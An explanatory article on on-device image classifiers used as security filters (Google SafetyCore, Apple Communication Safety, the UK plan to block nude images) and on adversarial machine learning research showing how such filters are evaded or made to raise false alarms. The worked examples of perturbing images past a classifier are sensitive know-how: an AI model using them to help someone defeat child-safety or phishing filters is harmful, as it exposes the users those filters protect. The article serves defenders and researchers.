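# On-device image classifiers as security filters: how adversaries defeat them and what defenders should assume

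## What are on-device image classifiers, and when does one become a security gate?

An on-device image classifier is a trained model, stored and run on the user's own phone or computer, that assigns an image to a category such as "nudity" or "phishing page". The image never has to leave the device. Phones use these models to blur naked pictures in messages, and Google's Chrome browser uses one to spot web pages that imitate a login page. Most of these classifiers are only advisory. The device blurs the picture, shows a warning and offers a button to continue. The UK government plans a law under which phones would refuse to take, send or show a nude image until the user proves they are an adult. This would make the classifier a security gate, meaning that its output determines whether the device shows, sends, blocks or reports an image, and that somebody gains if the output is wrong.

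### From picture to score to action

The software first shrinks the picture. A 12-megapixel photograph holds about 36 million numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, which is far too many for a small network to handle. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, so shrinking the picture discards more than 99% of the original values before classification starts.

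The network then passes what remains through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, a standard type for this work, each layer slides small grids of weights across the image and computes weighted sums of neighbouring values. Early layers detect edges and patches of colour, and later ones combine those into textures and shapes. An algorithm sets the weights during training, adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the errors on a large set of pictures that people have labelled. The last layer produces a raw number *z* for each category, and a standard function, *s* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), converts it to a score between 0 and 1. A raw value of 0 becomes 0.5, and 2 becomes about 0.88.

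A developer picks a threshold *t*, and the system acts when the score *s* is greater than *t*. For example, *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on stopping image generators from producing forbidden pictures, used the open-source nudity detector NudeNet in its evaluation. It counted an image as unsafe if the confidence for any of nine body-part labels was above 0.5. Those labels include exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so many beach photographs would count as unsafe even if the network worked correctly. The choice of labels and threshold therefore determines much of the filter's behaviour.

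The filter can err in two directions. A false negative is unwanted content that it lets through, and a false positive is harmless content that it flags. Suppose a phone checks 10,000 incoming pictures, 200 of them nude, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude | 180 | 20 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Harmless | 98 (false positives) | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

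Recall is the share of unwanted items that the filter flags, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unwanted, here 180 out of 278, or about 65%. The filter wrongly flags only 1% of harmless pictures, but there are so many of them that this adds 98 false flags, more than half the number of correct ones. With the same model, a higher threshold would flag fewer than 98 harmless pictures but miss more than 20 nude ones, and a lower threshold would do the reverse.

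### Why the model sits on the phone

Vendors give privacy as their first reason for checking images on the device. Apple and Google both state that they receive neither the pictures their nudity filters check nor the results. End-to-end encryption is a harder constraint. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, so the company server that relays it cannot inspect the contents. *Android introduce la scansione locale delle immagini*, from the Italian technology site ilsoftware.it, explains that software on the phone can analyse the content while it is still readable, before sending or after receipt. MacRumors likewise notes that Apple's Messages app keeps its end-to-end encryption with the nudity check switched on. Local processing also works without a network connection and avoids the delay of sending data to a server, which matters for live video calls.

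An on-device classifier has to be small because it shares memory, battery and processor time with everything else on the phone. Engineers therefore compress it, most often by quantisation, which stores the network's weights at lower numerical precision. A weight normally uses 32 bits. Quantisation to 8 bits leaves only 256 possible values, and the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the weights run from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.0078 apart, so no weight moves by more than about 0.0039. A network of five million weights shrinks from 20 megabytes to 5. The rounding errors shift the final scores slightly, which can change the verdict on a picture that scores 0.501, just above a threshold of 0.5, but not on one that scores 0.99.

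Small networks can do well on ordinary pictures. *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (2023) compared several models, including two versions of MobileNetV3, a network designed for phones, on three collections of images. All the convolutional networks, including MobileNetV3, reached high accuracy. The "tiny" version of ConvNeXt had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, did badly, but the paper attributed this to slow convergence in training, and six passes over the data may have been too few. However, the test used fixed collections of pictures, and vendors now want filters to detect more than nudity. Apple's latest systems, for example, also look for gore and violence.

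### What Google and Apple have built

On Android, a system service called SafetyCore classifies content on phones running Android 9 or later. According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, it stays inactive until an app calls it to classify a particular item, and then runs the classification on the phone. Many owners learned of it only when they found it installed without their asking, and talk of "content scanning" spread. Google responded in February 2025 by stating that SafetyCore does no client-side scanning, according to The Hacker News' *Android SafetyCore* (2025).

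Whether that is right depends on what "client-side scanning" means. If it means searching a phone's contents unasked, Google's description of SafetyCore rules it out. But critics of the UK plan use the term for any check of a message's content on the user's own device, and by that definition a nudity filter in a messaging app is client-side scanning by design. The assurance is also incomplete because, as ilsoftware.it points out, keeping the result away from Google's servers does not restrict what the app that requested it does with it.

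The service powers the sensitive content warnings in the Google Messages texting app. Google announced them in late 2024 and released them to all users after a beta test the following year, as Android Authority reported. When the classifier flags a picture, the app blurs it and warns anyone who tries to open, send or forward it. Google acknowledges that the feature misses some sensitive pictures and flags some harmless ones, but it doesn't give error rates.

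The warnings are off by default for adults and on by default for teenagers aged 13 to 17 who manage their own accounts. Both groups can change the setting. If a parent supervises a child's account, only the parent can turn the warnings off, through an app called Family Link. Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users* adds that the child cannot uninstall SafetyCore either. The child can still open a blurred picture, though. Tapping it brings up what Google calls a "speed bump", with help pages and a button to block the sender, and after one more tap the child chooses between "No, don't view" and "Yes, view". Sending a nude picture requires a swipe.

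Google may soon extend the nudity check beyond its own messaging app. In September 2026, *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes* (Siddiqui, 2026) described code in a test version of Android 17 that links SafetyCore to the Photo Picker, the system window through which many apps let a user choose a picture. An app could then request a check when the user selects a picture. The evidence is a single line describing a switch for the feature, and unfinished code like this is not always released. Siddiqui also notes that this check would miss a picture attached as an ordinary file, because it does not pass through the Photo Picker.

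Apple's counterpart, Communication Safety, has a wider scope. It is on by default for under-18s and works in Messages, AirDrop (Apple's system for sending files to nearby devices), FaceTime calls, shared albums and, when a child picks a picture to share, some third-party apps. Apple says the feature first responds as Google's does, by blurring the picture, warning the user and suggesting they turn to a trusted adult. A teenager can then confirm and continue, but since iOS 18 a child under 13 cannot view the picture until a parent enters the Screen Time passcode, if the parent has set one. In iOS 27, the current version, the parent can uncover part of the picture with a slider before deciding. Adults can turn on a separate feature, Sensitive Content Warning, and dismiss its warnings by tapping "Show".

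### Advice, block and report

The same model with the same threshold can serve very different purposes, and the consequences of its output matter more for security than the network's design.

Google's warnings are advisory, as are Apple's for anyone over 12, so a user can dismiss a false positive with a tap or two. The phone's owner has no need to trick the classifier, since dismissing the warning is easier. But someone who sends unsolicited nude pictures benefits if the recipient's phone fails to blur them, so even a dismissible filter is a security gate against that sender.

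Under Apple's passcode rule, children under 13 cannot unblock a picture themselves. A false positive therefore withholds a harmless picture until an adult steps in, and a child who wants to see a picture has a motive to get around the filter. TidBITS (2024) saw some merit in the rule even when the classifier is wrong, because the child must talk to a parent, who can look at the picture and correct the mistake. This only works if someone with the authority to override the classifier is nearby.

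A report to a third party has the most serious consequences, because a false positive can put an innocent person under suspicion. TidBITS recalls that Apple's original idea in 2021 was for a child's device to report the child to the parents. Apple's approach in iOS 27 is milder. When the classifier detects nudity in an iMessage or a FaceTime video call, it only gives the recipient the option to report the sender. If the recipient does so, the picture goes to Apple, whose reviewers may pass it to the police. Systems that search for known illegal images and report a match without asking anyone work differently, and a later section covers them.

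Android's programmers are building the distinction between advising and blocking into the operating system. Through a new interface, an app can submit an item and receive one of four verdicts, which Android Developers' *ContentClassificationResult* lists as allowed, warning, blocked and unclassified. The app doesn't receive the score behind the verdict. According to Android Developers' *ContentSafetyManager*, an app receives "unclassified" both when the classification fails and when the user has the feature switched off. This ambiguity doesn't matter much if the worst outcome is a missing blur, but it does if the app uses the verdict as a gate. Treating "unclassified" as "allowed" lets items through whenever the classifier fails. Treating it as "blocked" shuts out everyone who has the feature off, unless the app also checks whether the feature is active, which the interface permits.

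### The British plan to turn warnings into blocks

In December 2025, the UK government planned only to "encourage" Apple and Google to build nudity detection into their systems by default, according to a Financial Times report cited in MacRumors' *Apple Child Safety Features*. By 8 June 2026, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had given the companies three months to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images on phones and tablets. He threatened legislation with fines if they did not, and criminal liability for executives as a last resort. The government's announcement, *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, said that existing protections were often off by default and blurred images when they should block them, and that Apple's detection did not cover the camera, search or third-party messaging services. It cited a British product, HarmBlock,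 as proof that its demand was feasible.

The deadline ran out on 8 September. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told the House of Commons that Apple and Google had made "significant commitments", including progress on "blocking, not blurring", but that these fell short. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), the official record, shows that she committed the government to primary legislation and offered to reconsider if the companies built the protections first. The next day, the UK government's press release *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* set out the principles of the future law: devices must block nude images across all their features, including the camera and third-party apps; the filter must be on by default; and only an adult who passes a robust age check may lift it.

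"Impossible" is a strange standard for a classifier, which works with scores and thresholds. Taken literally, it means 100% recall, even on pictures made by people trying to get past the filter. The surest way to approach that with any given model is to lower the threshold until it also flags a great deal of harmless material. Blocking pictures at the camera adds another difficulty. *Britain to make Apple, Google block nude images on kids' devices* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Apple's and Google's current measures detect nudity in pictures that already exist, while the government wants to stop children from taking them.

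Apple said publicly that it shared the UK's aims and had shown officials its plans for strengthening Communication Safety. Its spokesman also said that since 2021 the feature "prevents" children from viewing or sharing nude pictures, which is an overstatement because a 14-year-old can confirm and continue. Google said it was pleased with the progress so far and committed to working with lawmakers. In private the companies seem to have been less comfortable. The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images* cites a Telegraph report that they had warned ministers about pictures that users would not want blocked, such as holiday photographs or an image meant for a doctor. Better accuracy would help with the holiday photographs, but the image for the doctor may well show nudity, and even a perfect nudity detector would then block it.

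Child-safety groups want the law passed soon. The NSPCC, a children's charity, called for legislation at the earliest opportunity. The Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online, argued in June that blocking on the device would make new abuse images much harder to create, and asked for it alongside protections on the platforms. Barnardo's, another charity, supported the plan but said that children who share images should get support and that the system should not criminalise them, a condition that bears on any later move towards reporting.

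Privacy groups object less to the aim of protecting children than to the means. Big Brother Watch called the aim a "noble goal" but criticised what it sees as digital identity checks and surveillance software. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, took a middle position in remarks that The Next Web quotes from the Guardian. He called client-side scanning "the least evil approach" but said it leaves in place an infrastructure for scanning messages. This seems the strongest of the privacy arguments because, even if the classifier never makes a mistake, a software update could change which category of images a mandatory filter on every phone detects.

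How much harm such a block could prevent is less clear than the speeches suggest. Nandy told MPs that children themselves had generated 91% of "these images", but Hansard has since attached a correction to that passage. In its June announcement, the government said instead that 91% of the *reports* of online child sexual abuse recorded in 2024 contained some self-generated content. The Internet Watch Foundation found that 73% of the abuse material it analysed in 2025 was not self-generated, according to LBC's *Block child sex abuse images on all devices sold in Britain*. Both figures can be true because they cover different years and count different things. A filter on children's phones could stop some new pictures at the source, but it would not affect most of the material the foundation analysed.

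Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026) described the legislation as in preparation on 10 November 2026, and no report of a bill reaching Parliament had appeared by 5 December. In September, it was still unclear which devices the law would cover. Campaigners called for a broader requirement in a November white paper, which proposes that every device sold in Britain, including those for adults, block child sexual abuse material. LBC's *Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones* reports that Nandy, asked about such a requirement on 1 December, said the government was "actively looking at" it.

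## Who wants to defeat the filter, and what can they do?

A filter on every phone sold in Britain would run on many phones whose owners do not want it. This is unusual in security, because device owners normally want their protections to work. Security engineers start from a threat model, which sets out who might attack a system, what they want, what they control and what they know. For an image filter, what adversaries control matters most, and it divides them into three distinct groups.

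### The hostile sender, the device holder and the cooperating pair

A hostile sender, such as a spammer, a phisher or someone who sends unsolicited nude pictures, wants to get a picture past a filter that the recipient wants in place. The sender controls every pixel of the picture until it is sent, but nothing on the recipient's phone, so the app, the model and the threshold all work as the vendor intended. The recipient also helps the defender by installing updates and reporting pictures that the filter misses. But the defender can't assume that incoming pictures resemble those in the training and test data. The sender's one constraint is that the picture must still have its intended effect on the person who sees it. A phishing page, for example, must still look like the bank's login page.

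A device holder is someone the filter restricts, such as a teenager under the planned British law or an adult who would rather not prove their age. Device holders choose which pictures and apps go on the phone, and a skilled one can also alter the app or the operating system. The defender then can't assume that the filter is running, that nobody has modified it, or that the app acts on its result. Vendors can take back some of this control, as Google does when it stops supervised children from uninstalling SafetyCore. However, most device holders probably won't attack the classifier if they can use an app it doesn't cover or borrow an older phone.

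Two people who both want the picture to arrive have the most freedom. They may be teenagers swapping pictures of themselves or adults trading illegal material, and between them they control the picture, both apps and both phones. The picture can be unrecognisable in transit as long as the recipient can restore it. If the sender encrypts it before it reaches the messaging app, a classifier in that app has nothing to recognise, and neither person will report the other. A check at the camera or on the recipient's screen would still have access to the real picture, and against that check each person can do only what any device holder can. An adult who pressures a child into sending pictures can create the same technical situation without the child's willing cooperation.

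### Getting past the filter, setting it off or removing it

All of these people may attempt evasion, which means changing unwanted content so that the filter passes it but people can still recognize it. An attacker can also induce a false alarm by making harmless content that the filter flags. A harasser could do this to get another person's posts blocked, and an opponent of the filter could cause so many false alarms that people switch it off.

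The remaining aim is to switch the filter off or replace it with one that passes everything. This is practical for device holders, who can work on their own phones for as long as they need. A hostile sender would first have to break into the recipient's phone, and an attacker with that access would have little need to defeat a nudity filter.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by their effect. An integrity violation makes a model produce wrong answers, an availability breakdown keeps people from using the system, and a privacy compromise reveals the training data or the model itself. Evasion and induced false alarms are both integrity violations. The taxonomy calls both "evasion", since its definition covers any altered input that the model puts in a category the attacker chose. It helps to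 distinguish the two for a filter, because a lower threshold makes evasion harder but false alarms easier to cause.

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy excludes attacks on the platform that runs the model, leaving them to ordinary cybersecurity. These attacks include much of what a device holder might do to remove a filter. The division is reasonable for researchers, but whoever builds the filter has to deal with attacks on both the model and the platform.

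### Spam filtering as a game

Spam filters ran into these problems long before image filters did. Early ones judged an email by its words and worked well until spammers began adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this as a game between the filter's owner and the spammer, each with gains and losses. The owner loses when spam gets through, and loses more when the filter blocks a genuine message. The spammer gains when spam gets through, but each change to the message reduces that gain because a heavily altered message sells less.

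Their filter was a naive Bayes classifier. It scores each word by the logarithm of how many times more often the word occurs in spam than in genuine mail, adds up the scores, and flags the message if the total is above a threshold. The spammer looks for the changes that bring the total down to the threshold with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the value of a delivered message. In the simplest version of the game, the spammer gains 20 units for a delivered message and loses 1 for each added word. Suppose a message is 6 points above the threshold and each well-chosen innocent word lowers the total by 0.5. The spammer then needs 12 words and comes out 8 units ahead. If the message were 11 points above, the spammer would need 22 words and would not add them, because the loss would exceed the 20 units gained.

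Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 genuine messages and 481 spam messages, in a setting where blocking a genuine message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam one. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 after the spammer added words. The researchers then built a filter that also estimated the probability that a spammer had altered some other message to produce the incoming one. It missed 93 spam messages and flagged no genuine mail. Swapping words for synonyms was harder to counter. After that attack, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the improved one still missed 164.

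The recovery is impressive, but it depends on each side knowing everything about the other, including the spammer's costs and the rule for choosing words. The adversary in this game also cannot alter genuine messages, so the result does not cover attacks that cause false alarms. When the game continued for many rounds of adding words, it never stabilized. Words that spammers added became signs of spam, so the spammers dropped them, and the filter then treated those words as innocent again.

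Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could learn by trial and error. In their scenario, the spammer opens a test account behind the target filter, sends messages to it and watches which ones arrive. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, then searches for a passing message with as few changes as possible from the ideal sales pitch. For filters that add up weighted yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, Lowd and Meek proved that the spammer can always find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of queries needed grows polynomially with the number of features, not exponentially.

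They tested the search on two types of filter, which they trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled by hand. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on the list of words the spammer could draw from, and the longest run took almost 6.5 million. Over half of the messages the search found were within 17% of the lowest possible cost. In 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the search could not get started because it never found a single word that changed the verdict.

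A mail provider could notice an account that receives 261,000 test messages, but no provider is watching when the filter runs on the attacker's own phone. If each check takes 10 milliseconds, the phone can run that many in about 44 minutes. Attacks also need fewer queries than they did in 2005. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 to get an input past a classifier.

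### How much does the attacker know?

Defenders can try to keep the model secret, a kind of protection that cryptographers gave up on long ago. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for military ciphers. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Only the key has to stay secret, and it is short and easy to change.

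An on-device classifier has nothing that corresponds to a key. Its behaviour depends on millions of weights, which the vendor copies to every phone and can't usefully change without retraining the model. The designer of a filter therefore can't rely on a secret that is easy to replace, as Kerckhoffs's principle allows the designer of a cipher to do. Under the same principle, though, the designer should plan for an attacker who has the model. The vendor can still keep the design private, as long as the filter's security doesn't depend on it.

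The usual terms for an attacker's knowledge are black-box, gray-box and white-box. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The attacker learns more from a numerical score than from a verdict alone, because a score shows whether a small change helped. Android's new interface gives apps one of four verdicts and no score, so it reveals less than an interface that returns a score. A white-box attacker, as Vassilev and colleagues define the term, knows everything, including the training data. They also class adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, as white-box. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two.

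Under a strict reading of these definitions, someone who has copied a model from a phone but has never seen its training pictures is a gray-box attacker. Other researchers would call this attacker white-box, since the model's structure and weights are enough to calculate which changes to a picture will lower its score. Such loose terminology is common. In their survey *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) complained that researchers had hardly formalised what attackers know, which made their threat models hard to compare.

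The NIST taxonomy regards black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the interface that every user has. That is surely right for a model on a server, but ordinary phone users already have the model file. Extracting a usable model from it can take work, but access to the file helps a hostile sender as much as the device holder. A spammer who buys the same phone as the victims can study the same filter, and has to guess only details such as which update a particular victim has installed.

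### Do users control their own inputs?

In *SoK*, the most recent survey of the subject, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) are sceptical about attacks through the input. Their July 2026 review covers attacks on AI models in phones and the defences against them, and distinguishes three types of adversary by where they interfere. An input-level adversary controls the data that goes into the model but leaves the model and the phone alone. A model-level adversary gets hold of the stored model to copy or alter it. An execution-level adversary observes or disturbs the phone while the model runs.

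Huang and colleagues consider model-level attacks often more practical, since anyone can install an app and take it apart. Execution-level attacks are practical on the attacker's own phone but much harder on someone else's. But Huang and colleagues call control over the input a strong assumption, because users normally decide what goes into the model. They list this among the field's open problems and add that manipulating inputs or repackaging an app is not feasible, and is detectable, once the system is on people's phones.

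That makes sense for the kind of app they have in mind, such as one that examines a photograph of the user's skin for signs of melanoma. The user takes the photograph and would be harmed by a wrong answer, so a stranger who wanted to cause one would have to interfere between the camera and the model.

In filtering, the adversary usually creates the input. A hostile sender composes the picture, and the recipient's phone accepts it because messaging apps are made to receive pictures from other people. A device holder controls the input, as Huang and colleagues assume, but in this case the user is the attacker. The objection therefore fails in the cases that matter most for a filter, including the cooperating pair.

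A finely calculated alteration to an image is much harder to deliver when the filter checks the live camera view, because the person holding the phone controls the scene but not the exact value of each pixel. A messaging app may also shrink or recompress a picture before the classifier gets it, which can destroy such an alteration. Huang and colleagues point out that having a copy of the model does not guarantee an attack that works on the whole system, because the phone transforms the input along the way. This also applies to filters, and it is a good reason to test attacks on the complete system, but it doesn't justify leaving input attacks out of the threat model.

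### Visual ad blockers

The person using an ad blocker wants the filter, but publishers and advertising networks are hostile senders who control the content it examines and can download the blocker to study it. Traditional blockers rely on lists of web addresses and fragments of page code, so publishers keep changing their addresses and code to get around them. Around 2018, developers started building blockers that recognise an ad by its appearance, hoping that publishers could not change that without spoiling the ad. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption.

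The researchers attacked seven classifiers. Some look for AdChoices, a logo that marks many online ads, and others look for the ads themselves. The classifiers examine single images, frames (parts of a page that the browser loads separately) or screenshots of whole pages. The middle columns give the errors on ordinary web content, and the last column gives the share of attempts in which an altered ad or page got past the classifier.

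| Classifier | What it looks for | Missed | Harmless items flagged | Successful evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hashing (a short image fingerprint) | AdChoices logo | 3 of 41 | 3 of 824 | 100% |
| SIFT (matches edges and corners) | Logo with text | 0 of 17 | 2 of 824 | 100% |
| Text recognition | Logo with text | 1 of 17 | 0 of 824 | 100% |
| Logo detector | Logo in a frame | 5 of 29 | 0 of 20 | 100% |
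| Ad classifier from earlier research | Ad in a frame | 21 of 39 | 0 of 20 | 100% |
| Percival | Large ad in a frame | 3 of 33 | 2 of 7 | 100% |
| Page detector | Ads in a screenshot | 6 of 30 | 2 | 95–100% |

Accuracy on ordinary images gave no protection against attack, as SIFT detected every logo in the normal test but none in the attack. The alterations were also tiny. For the three classifiers that examine frames, no pixel value changed by more than 4 steps on a scale of 255.

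The attack on the page detector worked even though no single party controls the whole input. A publisher cannot alter the ads that a network inserts, and the network does not know what the rest of the page will look like. Tramèr and colleagues therefore computed one faint pattern that worked across 200 screenshots of news sites. When a publisher laid it over the page, it hid every ad from the detector in 20 screenshots from other sites.

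The researchers also made detectors flag content that was not an ad. Publishers who want to know which visitors block ads can plant something harmless that only a blocker would remove, and the researchers designed a page footer that caused false detections on 19 of 20 pages. In a more worrying demonstration, one Facebook user's picture made the page detector mark another user's ordinary post as an ad and block it. The attacker needed no access to the victim's post, because the detector uses the whole screenshot to classify each part of it, and a picture in one place can therefore change the result for content nearby. Any filter that classifies a whole screen at once could have the same weakness.

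Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ad blockers face "essentially the worst threat model for visual classifiers". An ad blocker's opponents have access to the classifier, can prepare attacks offline, and benefit from both false positives and false negatives, while the blocker must decide almost instantly on an ordinary computer.

How far this carries over to phones depends partly on what the attacker has to preserve. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that research in this field usually assumes an attacker can make only imperceptible changes, which rarely matches a real threat. They argued that real attackers mostly need to preserve the content and can visibly change the rest. Tramèr and colleagues replied that ad blocking is an exception, because an ad network has a particular ad to show and wants visitors to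 notice no changes.

The people trying to defeat image filters on phones seem to differ in how freely they can alter an image. A phisher who imitates a bank's login page is almost as constrained as the advertising network. Someone who sends an unsolicited nude picture can crop it, tint it or put a border around it, as long as the recipient still recognises what it shows. A filter that withstood every imperceptible change could still fail against that sender.

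The study was also limited by its small test sets and by its page detector, which was the researchers' own imitation of Sentinel, a blocker that had not yet been released. Each attack targeted a single known classifier, though the researchers expected that attackers could extend the attacks to several at once. The person browsing was always on the defender's side, so the results don't cover a hostile device holder, who could simply uninstall the blocker. Real publishers also didn't need such refined methods at the time. Facebook, for example, was routinely getting past uBlock, a popular ad blocker, by scrambling the page code behind the word "Sponsored".

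## Why does high measured accuracy say little about an adversary?

SIFT's perfect result on ordinary logos is compatible with its complete failure under Tramèr and colleagues' attack because the two results measure different things. Testers calculate accuracy as the share of correct verdicts on a collection of pictures, which estimates how often the classifier will be right on similar pictures. An attacker has no reason to stick to similar pictures and looks for one that the classifier gets wrong. It hardly matters how rare such pictures are, provided the attacker can find one.

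### The average case and the worst case

To make this precise, write a picture as a list *x* of *n* numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. The classifier gives the picture a score *s*(*x*), and the filter flags it if the score is above the threshold *t*. Suppose the filter correctly flags a nude picture *x*. An adversarial example is an altered copy *x* + *δ* that meets two conditions:

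- *s*(*x* + *δ*) ≤ *t*, so the filter passes it;
- |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every *i*, so no colour value changes by more than a small limit *ε*.

In an induced false alarm, a harmless original scores at or below *t* and its altered copy scores above it. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so *ε* = 1/255 allows each value to move one step up or down, the smallest change such a file can record.

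Ordinary accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy counts a picture only if the classifier gets every version of it within the limit right. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a standard network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. It classified 94.78% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, but its robust accuracy with *ε* = 8/255 was 0%.

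Nobody can check every altered copy of a picture, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the pictures that the filter still classifies correctly. A better attack might cause errors on some of these, which is why Salvatore and colleagues call the measured figure an upper bound. A measured robust accuracy of 60% may therefore fall when somebody invents a better attack, though 0% can't fall any further. The figure also overstates the filter's security because it covers only changes within the limit *ε*, which a hostile sender can exceed.

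### What one step per colour value can do

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results and a constant *b*: *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *wₙxₙ* + *b*. It converts *z* to a score between 0 and 1. Suppose it classifies pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 inputs, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. It gives a nude picture a score of 95%, which corresponds to a *z* of about 2.94. The threshold is 50%, where *z* is 0.

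An attacker who knows the weights can lower a colour value by one step wherever the weight is positive and raise it by one step wherever the weight is negative. Each of these changes lowers *z* by 0.01/255, or about 0.00004. That is nothing by itself, but all the changes push the same way:

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

So *z* falls from 2.94 to −2.96, and the score drops from 95% to about 5%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general formula for this shift as *εmn*, where *ε* is the limit on each change, *m* is the average size of a weight, and *n* is the number of inputs. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each change stays the same.

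Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each colour value goes up or down. Each value changes by as much as before, but about half the changes raise *z* and half lower it, so they almost cancel. The typical shift in *z* is only *εm*√*n*, or about 0.015, which moves the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An attacker who knows the weights can shift *z* 388 times as far (the square root of 150,528) with changes of the same size.

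Random testing misses this weakness because about 75% of the changes must go in the right direction to get this picture past the filter. Random noise gets about 50% right, and with so many changes, that share almost never varies by more than half a percentage point. The chance that random noise of this size defeats the filter is less than 1 in 10^8000. A tester could try noisy copies for years without seeing one failure, even though an invisible change that defeats the filter exists and is easy to calculate.

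Tests with blur, poor light or recompression are similarly limited, because a tester who picks a level of blur isn't searching for the change that most reduces this particular model's accuracy. The tests are still worth running, since real phone pictures are often blurred and recompressed, and some of these changes shift scores a good deal.

Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of altered ones. Because the images were only 28 by 28 pixels, each pixel had to change by up to a quarter of its full range. The alterations were plainly visible, but people could still read the digits. They also tested whether training a neural network on randomly noisy digits would protect it. That network still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the adversarial examples, depending on the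 type of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

### Does the arithmetic carry over to deep networks?

A deep network has no fixed weight for each input, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the linear reasoning still applies, because developers build networks from components that respond almost linearly, which makes them easier to train. For small changes, a network should then behave much like a linear classifier whose weights are the network's gradient, the rates at which its output changes with each input. Changing every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the gradient, fooled deep networks. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

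*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this account. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear account were strictly true, a picture and its adversarial copy would lie in the same region. The paper found that they did not, and that the network's response was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This disproves the strict version of the account but doesn't explain why such a crude calculation works so well. Perhaps the response still slopes the same way overall despite many small bends. The linear example is useful for understanding how tiny changes add up, but it doesn't describe well what happens inside a network.

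Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the training data. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns that people can't see. Let the label *y* be +1 for a nude picture and −1 for a harmless one, and let a feature *f*(*x*) be any number computed from the picture *x*, shifted so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker changes every picture in the most damaging way the limit allows. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful raises accuracy on an ordinary test, but an attacker can manipulate it to mislead the classifier.

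In their main experiment, the researchers took training pictures from a collection with ten classes, altered each one almost invisibly until a standard network put it in a different class, and relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on the relabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels. When they had chosen the false classes at random, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, they gave all pictures of the same class the same false label, so a network that had learned from the visible content would have done badly on the test, but the new network still got 43.7% right. Something in the faint alterations must also occur in real pictures of the false class and help to identify them.

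This account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns, including fragile ones.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted that non-robust features might not be the only cause of adversarial examples, and later work supports this. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates the examples that exploit such features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of weights. The difference could matter to a vendor because retraining would presumably remove a particular bug, but a new model trained on the same data would probably rely on many of the same non-robust features.

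*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenged the description of these features as "useful". It argued that if they were as useful as the natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone, and it concluded that they are not real features in this sense. That weakens the claim that networks detect something real that people miss, but not the finding that networks trained in the usual way use these patterns.

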